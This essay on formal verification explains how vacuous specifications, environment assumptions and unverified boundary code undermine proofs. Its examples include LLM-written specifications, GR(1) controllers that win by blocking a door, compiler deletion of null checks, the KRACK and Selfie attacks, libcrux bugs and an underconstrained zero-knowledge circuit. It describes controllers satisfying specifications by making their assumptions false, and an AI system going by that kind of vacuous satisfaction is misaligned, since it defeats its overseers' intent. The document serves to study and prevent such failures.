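Few of these failures come from misunderstanding the problem. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems with a single correct output for each input, all of which GPT-5.3-Codex had specified incorrectly. The model solved 153 of them (82%) when asked for an ordinary Python program. It was less reliable at judging specifications. When it reviewed 191 of its own faulty ones, it marked 49 as correct.

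### Scores on given specifications

Models do much better when someone else supplies the specification. In the 2025 vericoding benchmark results that Tan quotes, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 67.5% of the Dafny tasks and GPT-5 mini solved 66.9%. For 82.2% of the tasks, at least one tested model found a solution. Tan's cowbell and farm tasks come from this benchmark, so some of these solutions may be equally hollow.

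Verina, another benchmark from 2025, covers code, specifications and proofs in Lean, and compares a model's specification with a reference. Tan built a system that splits each Lean task into smaller steps and revises failed proofs. It solved 7 of 42 previously unsolved Verina tasks.

The newest scores come from Ma and colleagues, who used different benchmarks. When the task was to write both code and proof, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 97.6% of the DafnyBench test tasks and 97.3% of those in SWE-Proof. In SWE-Proof, models write and verify a small Python program that captures how a real software project should behave once a reported issue is fixed. Ma and colleagues' own model solved all 109 SWE-Proof test tasks.

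They also asked their model to fix the issue in the project itself. The verifier checked the small program but not the fix. In the final test, 87.2% of the model's small programs verified, while only 72.5% of its fixes passed the project's own tests.

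## What goes wrong when a system may assume that its environment behaves?

A contract that begins `requires false` is obviously vacuous. A controller can also make a contract with a sensible precondition vacuous, by acting so that the precondition becomes false.

No controller can make deliveries through a door that never opens, so many specifications have the form "if the assumptions A hold, then the guarantees G hold". This implication, A → G, is true whenever A is false, so a controller can satisfy it by making A false. Controllers synthesised from temporal logic specifications sometimes do this. An optimising compiler can't make A false, but it may remove any part of a program that matters only when A is false.

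### Always and infinitely often

*Reactive synthesis* is the automatic construction of a controller from a specification. The specification describes infinite runs, since the controller should never stop working. The usual language is *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which adds operators for time to ordinary logic:

- G p, "always p", means that p is true at every step.
- F p, "eventually p", means that p is true now or at some later step.
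- GF p means that at every step, p is true then or later, so p is true *infinitely often*.

A door that opens at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on satisfies GF open, although the waits grow without limit. No finite observation can refute GF open, because the door may still open later.

Synthesis from full LTL can take time that is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Many robotics tools therefore accept only a restricted form, *generalised reactivity of rank 1*, or GR(1):

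(GF a₁ ∧ … ∧ GF aₘ) → (GF g₁ ∧ … ∧ GF gₙ)

If the environment keeps fulfilling each assumption a, the controller must keep fulfilling each guarantee g. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues report in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* that the effort of synthesizing a controller from this form grows only with the square of the number of states. Practical specifications also include starting conditions and rules about which steps each side may take.

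The synthesis tool treats the problem as a game in which the environment and the controller take turns. A controller strategy wins if it makes the formula true whatever the environment does within its rules. A specification is *realisable* if the controller has a winning strategy.

### A robot that blocks its own door

Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels from a depot to an office and goes back for more. A single door separates the two rooms. In each round, the environment opens or closes the door, and then the robot moves. If the door is open, the robot can cross in one move. The door swings over a mat on the depot floor. The robot can step onto the mat while the door is closed, and the door can't open while the robot stands there. The specification is

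GF open → (GF depot ∧ GF office).

The intended strategy is to stay off the mat and cross whenever the door is open. If the door opens infinitely often, the robot crosses infinitely often and keeps visiting both rooms.

In a different strategy, the robot steps onto the mat the first time it is in the depot with the door closed, and stays there. The door never opens again, so GF open is false and the formula is true, although the robot makes no more deliveries. This strategy also wins against every environment. If the robot never gets the chance to block the door, either it keeps crossing, or the door closes permanently while the robot is in the office, which makes the assumption false.

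Krishna, Mallik and Suman (2026), in *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games*, describe a vacuum-cleaning robot that wins in the same way. The standard algorithm does nothing to avoid such strategies. *Fully Generalized Reactivity(1) Synthesis* (2024) explains that the algorithm lets the controller reach its current goal, move closer to it, or wait, possibly forever, for an assumption to come true. Staying in the depot and standing on the mat both count as waiting.

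*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) traces the problem to how the algorithm ranks states. A state from which the controller can force its goal may get the same rank as one from which it can keep an assumption false forever, so the ranking can't guide the controller towards the intended strategy.

They demonstrate this with slugs, a widely used synthesis tool. Two robots share a maze of six cells, and each must keep visiting two opposite corners. Walls force both robots through the two middle cells. The specification for the first robot assumes that the second one keeps reaching its corners. In the strategy slugs produced, the first robot waits for the second to reach the upper half of the maze, then parks permanently in the lower corner that the second robot needs. If the second robot doesn't start moving at once, the first one parks in the middle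 passage instead.

Specifications that permit such strategies are called *non-well-separated*. Maoz and Ringert examined 79 specifications in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications* and found the problem to be common. Their test replaces the guarantees with an impossible one. If the controller can still win from a state that the environment can reach, it must be making an assumption false. In the delivery example, the robot could still win by standing on the mat.

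A controller can also fail to make progress less obviously, by entering a cycle from which it can never reach its goal. In *Realizability Is Not Enough*, Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) generated supervisors for tasks that included making coffee, moving objects with a robot and flying a quadcopter. The supervisors had to handle actions that might fail and need retrying. Some specifications that assumed fairness about these attempts were realisable, but the resulting strategies could enter such cycles. Conner and colleagues now check every strategy for these traps and do not produce an executable controller from one that contains them.

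### What the remedies cost

In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014), Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues compare the robot's trick to that of a coach who promises a win provided that no player gets injured, and then injures a player. They argue that, besides satisfying the implication, a good controller should meet its guarantees as well as possible when assumptions fail, keep trying when success isn't certain, and help the environment meet the assumptions. None of the methods they survey does all of this.

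The methods differ in how they value the four possible outcomes. In this table, only the order of the numbers within a column matters.

| Outcome | Standard synthesis | Error-resilient synthesis | Cooperative synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions and guarantees hold | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Only the guarantees hold | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Only the assumptions hold | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Neither holds | 1 | 1 | 0 |

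The robot on the mat produces the last outcome, which standard synthesis ranks equal to successful delivery and cooperative synthesis ranks lowest.

One early repair, **strict semantics**, changes the meaning of the implication so that the controller must obey its *safety* rules for as long as the environment has obeyed its own. It depends on the difference between safety rules, which a run violates at a definite step, and *liveness* rules such as GF open, which no finite run can violate. Bloem and colleagues attribute the repair to work on GR(1) that includes Klein and Pnueli's *Revisiting Synthesis of GR(1) Specifications* (2010).

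For example, suppose a component must answer every request with a grant at the next step. It may assume that requests keep coming and that nobody repeats a request before receiving a grant. If the component never grants anything, the environment must violate one of these assumptions after its first request, either by repeating the request or by sending no more. The component then satisfies the specification under the ordinary implication, but not under the strict reading, because it misses the grant before the environment violates an assumption.

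But if the component only has to grant each request *eventually*, it can again win by never granting any, because there is no definite step at which it violates the requirement. The same reasoning applies to the robot on the mat.

The strict reading requires no extra computation in slugs, which already uses it. It rules out strategies that break a safety rule first and force the environment to violate its assumptions later, but few specification authors would want such strategies.

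**Compatible assumptions.** A stronger precaution is to accept a specification only if the environment can meet the assumptions whatever the controller does. A tool can check this by solving the game with the roles reversed. Bloem and colleagues consider this condition rather strong. It would reject the delivery specification, even though a good strategy exists.

The author could repair that specification by changing the assumption to GF (open ∨ on the mat). A robot that stays on the mat then makes the assumption true, so it violates the specification by never visiting the office. A robot that stays off the mat can rely on the door as before. The repair takes almost no effort, but the author must first notice the problem with the mat.

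**Joint design.** The tool can instead design both sides together, requiring each to work with any version of the other that meets the other's specification. This requirement can rule out every solution. In an example from Bloem and colleagues, process 1 must raise a signal infinitely often but never twice in a row. Process 2 must copy the signal one step later and never stay silent for two steps in a row. Both can succeed if process 1 raises its signal at every second step. But process 1 may also signal less often, and then process 2 can't follow both of its rules. No design for process 2 works with every permitted process 1, so the method finds no solution.

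Majumdar and colleagues keep the original formula but require the strategy to be **non-conflicting**, meaning that after any finite sequence of moves, the environment can still continue in a way that meets all its liveness assumptions. Waiting in the depot satisfies this requirement, but standing on the mat violates it.

Adding another LTL formula can't express this requirement. If the robot stays in the depot and the door never opens, the run is the same whether or not the door could have opened, so no condition on single runs can distinguish the two cases. Like secrecy under refinement, the requirement is a property of the whole set of behaviours.

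The usual GR(1) algorithm nests three loops of a particular kind, and the new one nests four. With d such loops and n states, the running time is at most a constant multiple of n^⌈d/2⌉ (d/2 is rounded up). The exponent is 2 for both algorithms, so the worst-case growth is the same, although the new one may still take longer on a particular problem.

Non-conflicting synthesis rules out solutions that depend on blocking the environment. Suppose the robot starts on the mat with the door closed, and the office is bricked up so that the robot can never enter it. Ordinary synthesis still returns a controller, which keeps the robot on the mat forever. Non-conflicting synthesis reports that no controller exists, which is more useful to the specification's author. But if the environment really is an opponent, the author may want to block it.

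Later work has the same aim. Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert (2024), in *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, synthesise controllers that never prevent the environment from meeting an assumption, even when they could. In robotics, *Resolving Ambiguity via Dialogue to Correct Unsynthesizable Controllers for Free-Flying Robots* (2023) modifies synthesis with the slugs tool so that the robot does not stop the environment from reaching its goals.

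Even a robot that never blocks its environment from meeting the assumptions may do nothing useful once an assumption fails by itself. If a building has ten doors and one jams, the formula is true whatever the robot does, so the robot may ignore the nine rooms it could still visit. Some synthesis methods make a controller robust to such failures, but Krishna and colleagues note that combining them directly with a ban on blocking takes time doubly exponential in the number of assumptions and guarantees.

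Their alternative is to compute a separate non-blocking strategy for every subset of the assumptions, or 1,024 strategies for ten doors. While the robot runs, it estimates which doors keep opening and increasingly uses the strategy for that set. In tests, it settled on the right strategy within a few hundred steps. The proof that it eventually does so assumes that the robot's movements don't affect which doors work, as long as it blocks none, and that each working door opens within some fixed interval. The proof doesn't cover an opponent who times the doors to frustrate the robot.

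### How a compiler deletes a safety check

A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, and an optimising compiler tries to make those instructions run faster. A C compiler's specification is the C language standard. The standard gives some operations *undefined behaviour*, meaning it places no requirements on what a program does if it performs them. Examples are reading memory through a *null pointer* (an address that refers to no object) and adding two signed integers whose sum is too large to store.

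The compiler may therefore assume that the program never does these things. Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues (2013), in *Towards Optimization-Safe Systems*, state the rule precisely. A compiler may replace program P with P′ if, for every input, one of these conditions holds:

- P and P′ give the same result without undefined behaviour.
- P has undefined behaviour, in which case P′ may do anything.

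This is a contract whose precondition is "P has no undefined behaviour on this input". Unlike the robot, the compiler doesn't choose the input, so it can't make the precondition false. It can still save time by ignoring all the inputs for which the precondition is false.

In 2009, this freedom helped to create a serious security hole in Linux. A driver for virtual network devices contained code equivalent to this:

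```
struct sock *sk = tun->sk;
if (!tun)
    return POLLERR;
```

The first line reads the field `sk` from the object at the address `tun`. The next two lines return an error if `tun` is null. The compiler can remove the check by the following reasoning:

1. If `tun` is not null, `!tun` is false and the function doesn't return the error. Removing the check changes nothing.
2. If `tun` is null, the first line already has undefined behaviour. The standard permits anything from then on, including carrying on without the check.
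3. Removing the check is therefore legal for every input.
4. The program without the check has fewer instructions, so the optimiser prefers it.

The mistake would usually have done limited damage, because the kernel normally forbids access to the memory at address zero, so reading through a null pointer would stop the process. But an attacker could sometimes make that memory accessible, and then the read would succeed. The check should then have stopped the function. Without it, the kernel continued with data that the attacker could control. According to CIRCL's vulnerability record, *CVE-2009-1897*, the flaw affects Linux versions 2.6.30 and 2.6.30.1 and could let local users gain extra privileges.

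The Register (2009) reported that the source code correctly tested for a null pointer and that the compiler removed the test. Wang and colleagues point out that the programmer had put the test after the pointer was already in use. The source therefore contained a real bug, and the compiler followed the standard, but removing the test turned a likely crash into a way to take over the machine. Linux's developers responded by compiling the kernel with an option that keeps such checks.

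### How common are these deletions?

Wang and colleagues tested 12 C compilers on six checks that programmers had written to catch errors. In the table, p is a pointer and x is a signed integer. When they tested several versions of a compiler, the count includes only the newest.

| Check | What the programmer wanted to catch | Compilers that deleted it |
|---|---|---|
| `p + 100 < p` | An address too large to store | 6 |
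| `!p`, after reading through p | A null pointer | 4 |
| `x + 100 < x` | A sum too large to store | 8 |
| `x + 100 < 0`, with x known to be positive | A sum too large to store | 3 |
| `!(1 << x)` | A shift by too many binary places | 1 |
| `abs(x) < 0` | The most negative integer, which has no positive counterpart | 4 |

The third check works on processors where a sum that is too large wraps round to a negative number. But the compiler may assume that the sum never gets too large, and in ordinary arithmetic x + 100 is never less than x, so the compiler can replace the check with "false". Every compiler deleted at least one of the six checks. Two did so even at their lowest optimisation level, so turning optimisation down is not a reliable defence.

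Wang and colleagues also built a tool, Stack, to find at-risk code. It first simplifies a program without assuming that undefined behaviour never occurs, then simplifies it again with that assumption. Code that disappears only in the second pass is *unstable*. Between July 2012 and March 2013, they used Stack to find 160 previously unknown bugs that developers confirmed and fixed.

Stack also reported unstable code in 3,471 of 8,575 packages for the Debian operating system, or 40%. A single report was enough for a package to count, and some reports were harmless, so 40% is not the share of packages that an attacker could exploit. In the database Postgres, for example, Stack produced 68 reports. Developers quickly fixed 9, existing compilers deleted the checks in another 29, no tested compiler yet deleted the checks in 26, and the remaining 4 concerned checks that were unnecessary.

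One Postgres bug shows how hard it is for experienced programmers to avoid undefined behaviour. A 64-bit signed integer ranges from −2⁶³ to 2⁶³ − 1, so dividing −2⁶³ by −1 gives a result one larger than the maximum. The Postgres developers checked for this after the division, when the undefined behaviour had already happened. On common 64-bit processors, a user could crash the database server with a single query.

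Wang and colleagues suggested checking whether the two numbers were −2⁶³ and −1 before dividing. The developers preferred to test whether negating the first number left its sign unchanged. But negating −2⁶³ is also undefined, because 2⁶³ is too large for a signed 64-bit integer, so a compiler may delete that check too, although none of the 12 compilers did so at the time.

### How much speed does the freedom buy?

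Compiler developers defend these optimisations as necessary for fast programs, and individual gains can be large. *Exploiting Undefined Behavior in C/C++ Programs for Optimization* (Popescu and Lopes, 2025) describes a simple loop that runs up to 40% faster on some processors if the compiler may assume its counter never overflows.

To measure the effect on whole programs, Popescu and Lopes identified 18 ways in which the LLVM compiler uses undefined behaviour and added a way to switch each one off. They ran 129 performance tests on 24 programs, including a database, a video encoder and cryptographic software, on Intel, AMD and ARM processors. They treated differences of up to 2% as noise.

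On average, the programs slowed down very little. The effects were smaller on the Intel and AMD processors, which can often execute a few extra instructions without taking longer. On ARM, switching off the optimisations made programs faster on average when the compiler used *link-time optimisation*, which analyses the whole program at once instead of one file at a time.

Some programs did slow down noticeably, and Popescu and Lopes examined 12 of the larger changes in detail:

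| What they found | Cases | Change in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Link-time optimisation recovers the loss | 2 | −13% in both |
| Moderate improvements to LLVM would recover the loss | 5 | −2.1% to −4.2% |
| No standard compiler technique recovers the loss | 2 | −3% and −4% |
| The program itself had a bug | 1 | −1% |
| The program became faster | 2 | +3% and +7% |

Keeping null-pointer checks, the fix for the Linux bug, caused one of the five recoverable losses. It slowed a compression program by 3.2% because LLVM did not detect that the program had already used the pointer safely.

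These results weaken the argument that compilers need all this freedom, at least for ordinary applications. They cover only one compiler, and other programs may depend more on that freedom. Popescu and Lopes cite studies of scientific computing that put the possible gain from perfect information about undefined behaviour at up to 20%. Switching off the optimisations doesn't repair the source code. A program that reads through a null pointer still has a bug, but the compiler no longer removes the check that might limit the damage.

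## How are verified systems attacked through what their proofs left out?

A security proof shows that a property holds in a simplified description of a system, which sets out the steps each participant takes and what an attacker can do. A system with a correct proof can still be attacked if the property does not cover the harm or the description omits something the attacker uses.

### A Wi-Fi key installed twice

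WPA2 is the security protocol of most Wi-Fi networks. When a laptop joins a network, it and the access point (usually a router) agree on a fresh encryption key through a *four-way handshake*:

1. The access point sends a random number.
2. The laptop replies with its own random number. Both sides compute a session key from the two numbers and a secret they already share, such as one based on the Wi-Fi password.
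3. The access point sends a second key, for messages addressed to the whole network.
4. The laptop confirms receipt and *installs* the session key, meaning that it starts to encrypt with it.

In 2005, researchers proved that the session key stays secret and that each side confirms the other's identity. The usual encryption protocol, CCMP, had also been proved secure, as long as the laptop never encrypts two messages with the same key and the same *nonce* (here, a message counter). Installing a key resets the counter.

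Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens discovered in 2017 that an attacker can make the laptop install the same key twice. As Vanhoef explains in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, the attacker copies the access point on another radio channel and passes messages between the laptop and the real access point, but blocks message 4. When message 4 doesn't arrive, the access point sends message 3 again. The laptop then reinstalls the key already in use, so the counter restarts and the next messages reuse old nonces.

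This is dangerous because the laptop encrypts a message by combining it with a *keystream*, a sequence of bits that depends only on the key and the nonce. The combining operation, ⊕, gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. If the attacker knows that the laptop encrypted 0110 as 1101, they can compute the keystream as 0110 ⊕ 1101 = 1011. If the laptop then reuses this keystream and sends 1000, the attacker can recover the message as 1000 ⊕ 1011 = 0011.

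The attacker never learns the session key and cannot impersonate either side in the handshake, so both properties proved in 2005 remain true. The proofs did not model when a device installs a key, so they could not check that it installs each key only once. The attack lets someone decrypt and replay messages under CCMP, and also forge them under two other encryption protocols, TKIP and GCMP.

Following the standard closely made some devices less safe. Windows and iOS violated the standard by refusing a repeated message 3. This protected them from this version of the attack, but not from a similar one on the key shared by the whole network. A remark in the standard suggested clearing the session key from memory after installing it. Android 6.0 and some Linux software did this, so when they received message 3 again, they installed an all-zero key.

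According to *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020), Vanhoef and Piessens argued only informally that their first countermeasures would work, and IEEE, which publishes the standard, adopted a slightly different one. In 2018, Vanhoef and Piessens found new attacks that got past both. IEEE then added further countermeasures to its draft.

Cremers and colleagues built the first model of WPA2 detailed enough to show these attacks. It covers key installation, repeated messages, and even a power-saving mode that looks irrelevant to security. They also had to change what the attacker could do. Models of this type traditionally assume perfect cryptography, so an attacker without the key learns nothing from an encrypted message. A repeated nonce is harmless under that assumption, so adding key installation alone to the old model might not have revealed the problem.

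Cremers and colleagues analysed the model with Tamarin, a tool that either proves a property of a protocol or looks for an attack on it. Without countermeasures, the key-reinstallation attacks are possible in the model. They proved that, with certain countermeasures Vanhoef and Piessens had suggested, both kinds of key stay secret and the handshake confirms the participants' identities.

### A client that talks to itself

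TLS protects most web traffic, and researchers proved security properties of version 1.3 before its design was final. In a typical connection, the server proves its identity with a certificate. Two parties that already share a secret key can use that key instead. Each then treats knowledge of the key as proof that it is talking to the other.

In their 2019 paper *Selfie*, Drucker and Gueron showed that this reasoning fails when one machine acts as both client and server. Suppose machines A and B share a key, and A opens a connection to B. An attacker intercepts A's messages and sends them back. The server software on A has the key and answers correctly, so the client software on A accepts the replies as B's. The attacker does not need the key. Drucker and Gueron demonstrated the attack on OpenSSL, a widely used implementation of TLS.

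nadim.computer's *Selfie's Reflections on Formal Verification for TLS 1.3* (2019), a blog post by Nadim Kobeissi, explains why two sets of proofs that Kobeissi had co-written missed the attack. One set used a property that was too weak. It counted authentication as correct if the key connected the client to the server, but also if it connected the client to itself. The other set used a model in which each key belonged to exactly one client and one server. That rule would have prevented the attack, but the TLS 1.3 specification did not contain it.

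Kobeissi considered the practical danger small, because a client that receives its own messages will usually find them meaningless and close the connection. This is plausible for a web browser, which sends requests only a server can answer, but less convincing for the networks of equal machines that Drucker and Gueron had in mind. Suppose machine A asks machine B, "Do you have a copy of file 7?", and deletes its own copy if the answer is yes. If the question comes back to A, A answers yes and deletes what may be the only copy.

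Kobeissi also argued that the researchers had stated the scope of their proofs and concentrated on much more damaging attacks, several of which had affected earlier versions of TLS. That is a fair defence of the research, but anyone deploying TLS still had to know that the proofs did not cover a machine that plays both roles with the same key.

Drucker and Gueron proposed combining such keys with server certificates, or allowing only one client and one server to share each key. They also added the missing assumptions to an existing proof model, which changes what the proofs guarantee for keys distributed outside TLS. A later IETF standard, RFC 9258, defines how to import such keys into TLS 1.3 and has an appendix on Selfie. The standard lets the parties include their roles or identities when they derive the key for a connection, so that a party no longer accepts its own reflected messages.

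### Bugs around three verified distributed systems

Pedro Fonseca and colleagues published a broader study in 2017. They examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that coordinate data across several computers and whose developers had proved them correct. By reading the code and testing it, Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the proved part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |
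| Specification | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |

They found no mistakes in the proved distributed protocols, the part programmers find hardest to get right. But several of the bugs could crash a server or return wrong results to its users. One specification for IronFleet did not require the system to carry out each client request exactly once, so a version that carried out a request twice could have passed verification.

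Three research prototypes are too few to give a general bug rate, but where the mistakes occurred is more informative. Most were at the boundary between proved and unproved code, where the proof assumed, for example, that the network code would deliver a message in the form it was sent.

### A compression library written and proved by AI

The same pattern appeared in 2026 in software that people had not written. Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a compression library in Lean, and proved it correct. One of its main theorems is that for all data d of less than 1 gigabyte and every compression level ℓ,

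decompress(compress(d, ℓ)) = d.

The theorem would also hold for a library that left data unchanged when compressing and decompressing, though lean-zip's other proofs cover the compression format. The theorem also applies only to files produced by lean-zip's own compressor, so it doesn't cover a file that an attacker can write by hand.

In April 2026, Kiran Gopinathan tested the library by *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically altered inputs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes the experiment. Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation so that the proofs would not lead Claude, the AI agent doing the tests, to give up. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and executed the code more than 105 million times.

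No memory errors were found in lean-zip's proved code, but two bugs were found elsewhere. Both start with a field in a ZIP file's header that gives the size of the compressed data. The part of lean-zip that reads these headers had no theorems, and it passed the size on without comparing it with the actual size of the file. The header of a 156-byte file could give a size of several exabytes. lean-zip then tried to reserve that much memory and crashed, whereas the ordinary `unzip` program detects the mismatch.

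The second bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes of memory, but it calculated this sum with 64-bit numbers, which wrap round to 0 at 2⁶⁴. If the header gave n as 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum was 2⁶⁴ + 23, which wrapped round to 23. The runtime then reserved only 23 bytes and read the file into that space, overwriting whatever came after it. Every version of Lean 4 at the time had this bug, and Lean's developers prepared a fix.

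The missing specification and the runtime fault need different repairs. Someone could specify and prove that the header reader never requests more data than the file contains, which would also have prevented a ZIP file from triggering the runtime fault. But no theorem about lean-zip's source code can establish that the runtime reserves memory correctly, because such theorems depend on the assumption that the runtime is correct.

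Programmers on Hacker News argued over whether Gopinathan had found a bug in a verified program. Critics of the title pointed out that the theorems were still true and that nobody had claimed to prove the header reader correct. Others replied that people run the whole program, so a crash matters wherever it starts. Both descriptions are accurate. The dispute matters mainly for advertising, because most users think "verified" covers the whole program, while specialists take it to cover only the parts with theorems.

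Gopinathan's result also supports the use of proofs. Compression libraries written in C have had memory errors for decades, and an intensive search found none in the verified code. Gopinathan compares this with a 2011 study of compilers, which found bugs in the unverified front end of the CompCert compiler but none in its verified optimisation passes.

### The dispute over libcrux

Cryptographic libraries are among the most common targets of verification, and in 2026 one of them, libcrux, became the subject of a public dispute. The company Cryspen develops libcrux in Rust. The library implements ML-KEM, which lets two parties agree on a secret, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. Both are US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Cryspen translates parts of the Rust code into F*, a language for writing programs and proofs.

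A serious bug in libcrux had already come to light in late 2025. For processors that lack a particular instruction, the library had an unverified substitute, which gave wrong results. According to an advisory from GitHub (2025), this corrupted a basic hash function and led to wrong shared secrets and invalid signatures. Cryspen fixed the bug in the next version.

In February 2026, Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, published *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography*, which contrasted further bugs with Cryspen's advertising of "the highest level of assurance". Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026) eventually described thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. The table describes eight of the thirteen.

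| Fault | Where | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A 32-bit message counter wraps round to 0. | Unverified code | Nonces repeat, as in the Wi-Fi attack. |
| The code accepts a public key that forces the shared secret to zero. | Unverified code | An attacker can predict the session keys. |
| The code does not handle a decryption error. | Unverified code | One malformed message crashes the program. |
| A size check on signatures never takes effect. | Unverified code | The program skips a check that the ML-DSA standard requires. |
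| A rounding constant is wrong. | ML-KEM specification | The specification describes a different function from the standard. |
| A conversion step is missing. | ML-KEM specification | The specification adds numbers in incompatible forms. |
| A lemma limits 12-bit values to 0 and 1. | ML-KEM proof | The proof relies on a false statement. |
| A processor's multiplication instruction has the wrong definition. | ML-DSA specification | Proofs for that processor rely on false axioms. |

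The counter in the first row wraps around after about 4.3 billion messages, or 50 days at 1,000 messages a second. Few connections last that long, but an encryption routine's contract that requires a fresh nonce helps only if someone proves that the caller supplies one.

Karthikeyan Bhargavan, a co-founder of Cryspen, responded on 12 February in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He wrote that proofs had never covered all of libcrux and that several recent bugs were in unverified parts, while none had turned up in the verified code. He also described nine years of experience with HACL*, an older verified library that Firefox and Linux use. It contains about 135,000 lines of generated code and 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. Users most often found bugs in the connecting code, which makes up about 1% of the total. Twice, the developers found errors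 in the specifications and had to change the code and proofs.

The same day, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) presented the three ML-KEM errors in the table. ("CE Labs" is Cryspen.) The rounding error is the easiest to follow. ML-KEM shrinks a number to d bits to save space, and later expands the shortened number y to roughly 3329 · y / 2ᵈ. To round to the nearest whole number, a program adds half the divisor before dividing and then discards the fraction:

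⌊(3329 · y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋.

The specification always added 1664 instead of 2ᵈ⁻¹. The author had apparently copied 1664 from the shrinking step, where it is the right constant because that step divides by 3329. For d = 1 and y = 0, the specification gave 832 instead of the correct result, 0.

Symbolic Software claims that the specification was wrong for every input at each of the five values of d that ML-KEM uses. This is true for d = 1, 4, 5 and 10, but for d = 11 the two formulas agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 inputs, including 0. Someone who tested the specification on a few inputs with d = 11 could have missed the error.

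The running code used the correct formula, so attackers could not exploit this mistake. The mistake stayed in the specification for 18 months because the build system *admitted* the relevant proof, or accepted it without checking it. A real check would have exposed the error by failing, since correct code cannot match a wrong specification. Careful programming and testing, rather than this proof, therefore made the code correct.

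The false lemma went undetected in a similar way. The build system skipped slow proofs by default, and Symbolic Software found no automated run that enabled them. Yet Cryspen's documentation listed the file as fully verified. Bhargavan had written that developers must reverify all the code before they accept any change, which is hard to reconcile with a build that skips some proofs.

Bhargavan's claim that the verified code had no bugs depends on what counts as verified code. The ML-KEM errors are all in specifications and proofs, and the programs they describe were correct. But verification is meant to let people rely on the proof instead of inspecting the program, and they could not rely on the proofs for these modules.

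Cryspen repaired many of the faults. It fixed the missing signature check on 4 March and credited its discoverer, as Symbolic Software (2026) acknowledged. A vulnerability record from August, VulnCheck's *libcrux before 0.0.6 Cryptographic Implementation Bug Fixes* (2026), lists repairs to key validation and to the crash on malformed messages. Cryspen also began rewriting its documentation to state more precisely what it had proved. A blog post hostile to Cryspen, flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, quotes Bhargavan as telling The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories," referring to the company's public warnings.

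Kobeissi also found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library. The two projects differed in how they managed these failures, including how clearly they documented the limits of their proofs and whether they ran the proofs automatically after each change. A second paper, *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026), studied the tool that translates libcrux's Rust code into F*. It reports that the translation can distort the code, in which case a valid proof applies to a slightly different program from the one people run.

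### Correct answers that leak secrets

A program can meet a complete specification of its output and still reveal a secret through its running time. Suppose a server compares a secret 16-byte code with a user's guess, one byte at a time, and stops at the first difference. It always gives the right answer, but it takes slightly longer when more of the opening bytes match, so an attacker who can measure the delay can find the bytes one by one. Each byte has 256 possible values, so this takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, compared with up to 3.4 × 10³⁸ for guessing the whole code at once.

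Cryptographers therefore write *constant-time* code, whose running time does not depend on secrets. A compiler may undo this by adding a shortcut that leaves the output unchanged. Bhargavan warns that libcrux has no proof against timing leaks in the compiled program, and advises anyone worried about them to contact Cryspen before using libcrux.

One way to close this gap is to verify the machine instructions themselves. Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental library announced on 28 November, takes this approach. Language models wrote all of its code in assembly language, which corresponds closely to the instructions a processor executes. For each algorithm and type of processor, a Lean proof shows that the code computes the specified function in constant time.

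This removes the compiler from the trusted base. It also lets the models optimise the code aggressively, because a faster version that gives a wrong answer or breaks the timing rule fails the proof. The developers still have to describe each algorithm and each processor's instructions correctly. The wrong multiplication rule in libcrux was a mistake in this kind of description.

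## How can a missing equation let someone prove a false claim?

Attackers usually have to get around a verified system's proof, but in a *zero-knowledge proof system* the attacker can write the proof. The *prover* runs a computation and sends the *verifier* a short proof that the result is correct. The verifier checks the proof without repeating the computation or seeing the prover's private data. Some cryptocurrencies use such proofs to hide who pays whom.

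A developer writes the computation as a set of polynomial equations, called a *circuit*, instead of as an ordinary program. The prover then finds a value for every variable, and these values are called the *witness*. The proof shows that the prover has values that satisfy the equations, but not how the prover obtained them, so the equations are the specification. A circuit is *underconstrained* if its equations allow values that the intended computation would never produce.

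### Proving that 5 is zero

Circuits use arithmetic in a *finite field*. The simplest kind contains the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is prime, and replaces every result with its remainder after division by p. Real systems use very large primes, but this example uses 13. In this field 5 × 8 = 1, because 40 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 13, so 8 is called the *inverse* of 5. Every number except 0 has exactly one inverse.

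Suppose a circuit must output 1 if its input is 0, and output 0 otherwise. Polynomial equations have no "if", so the usual solution asks the prover for an extra value, inv, and imposes two equations:

out = 1 − in × inv

in × out = 0

For in = 5, an honest prover sets inv = 8. The first equation gives out = 1 − 1 = 0, and the second holds because 5 × 0 = 0.

Without the second equation, a cheating prover can set inv = 0 and get out = 1 − 5 × 0 = 1. The verifier then accepts a proof that 5 is zero. Restoring the second equation prevents this, because 5 × 1 is not 0. Omitting the first equation instead would let a prover prove that 0 is not zero.

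| Equations in the circuit | Possible outputs for in = 5 | Possible outputs for in = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | 1 |
| Only out = 1 − in × inv | Any number | 1 |
| Only in × out = 0 | 0 | Any number |

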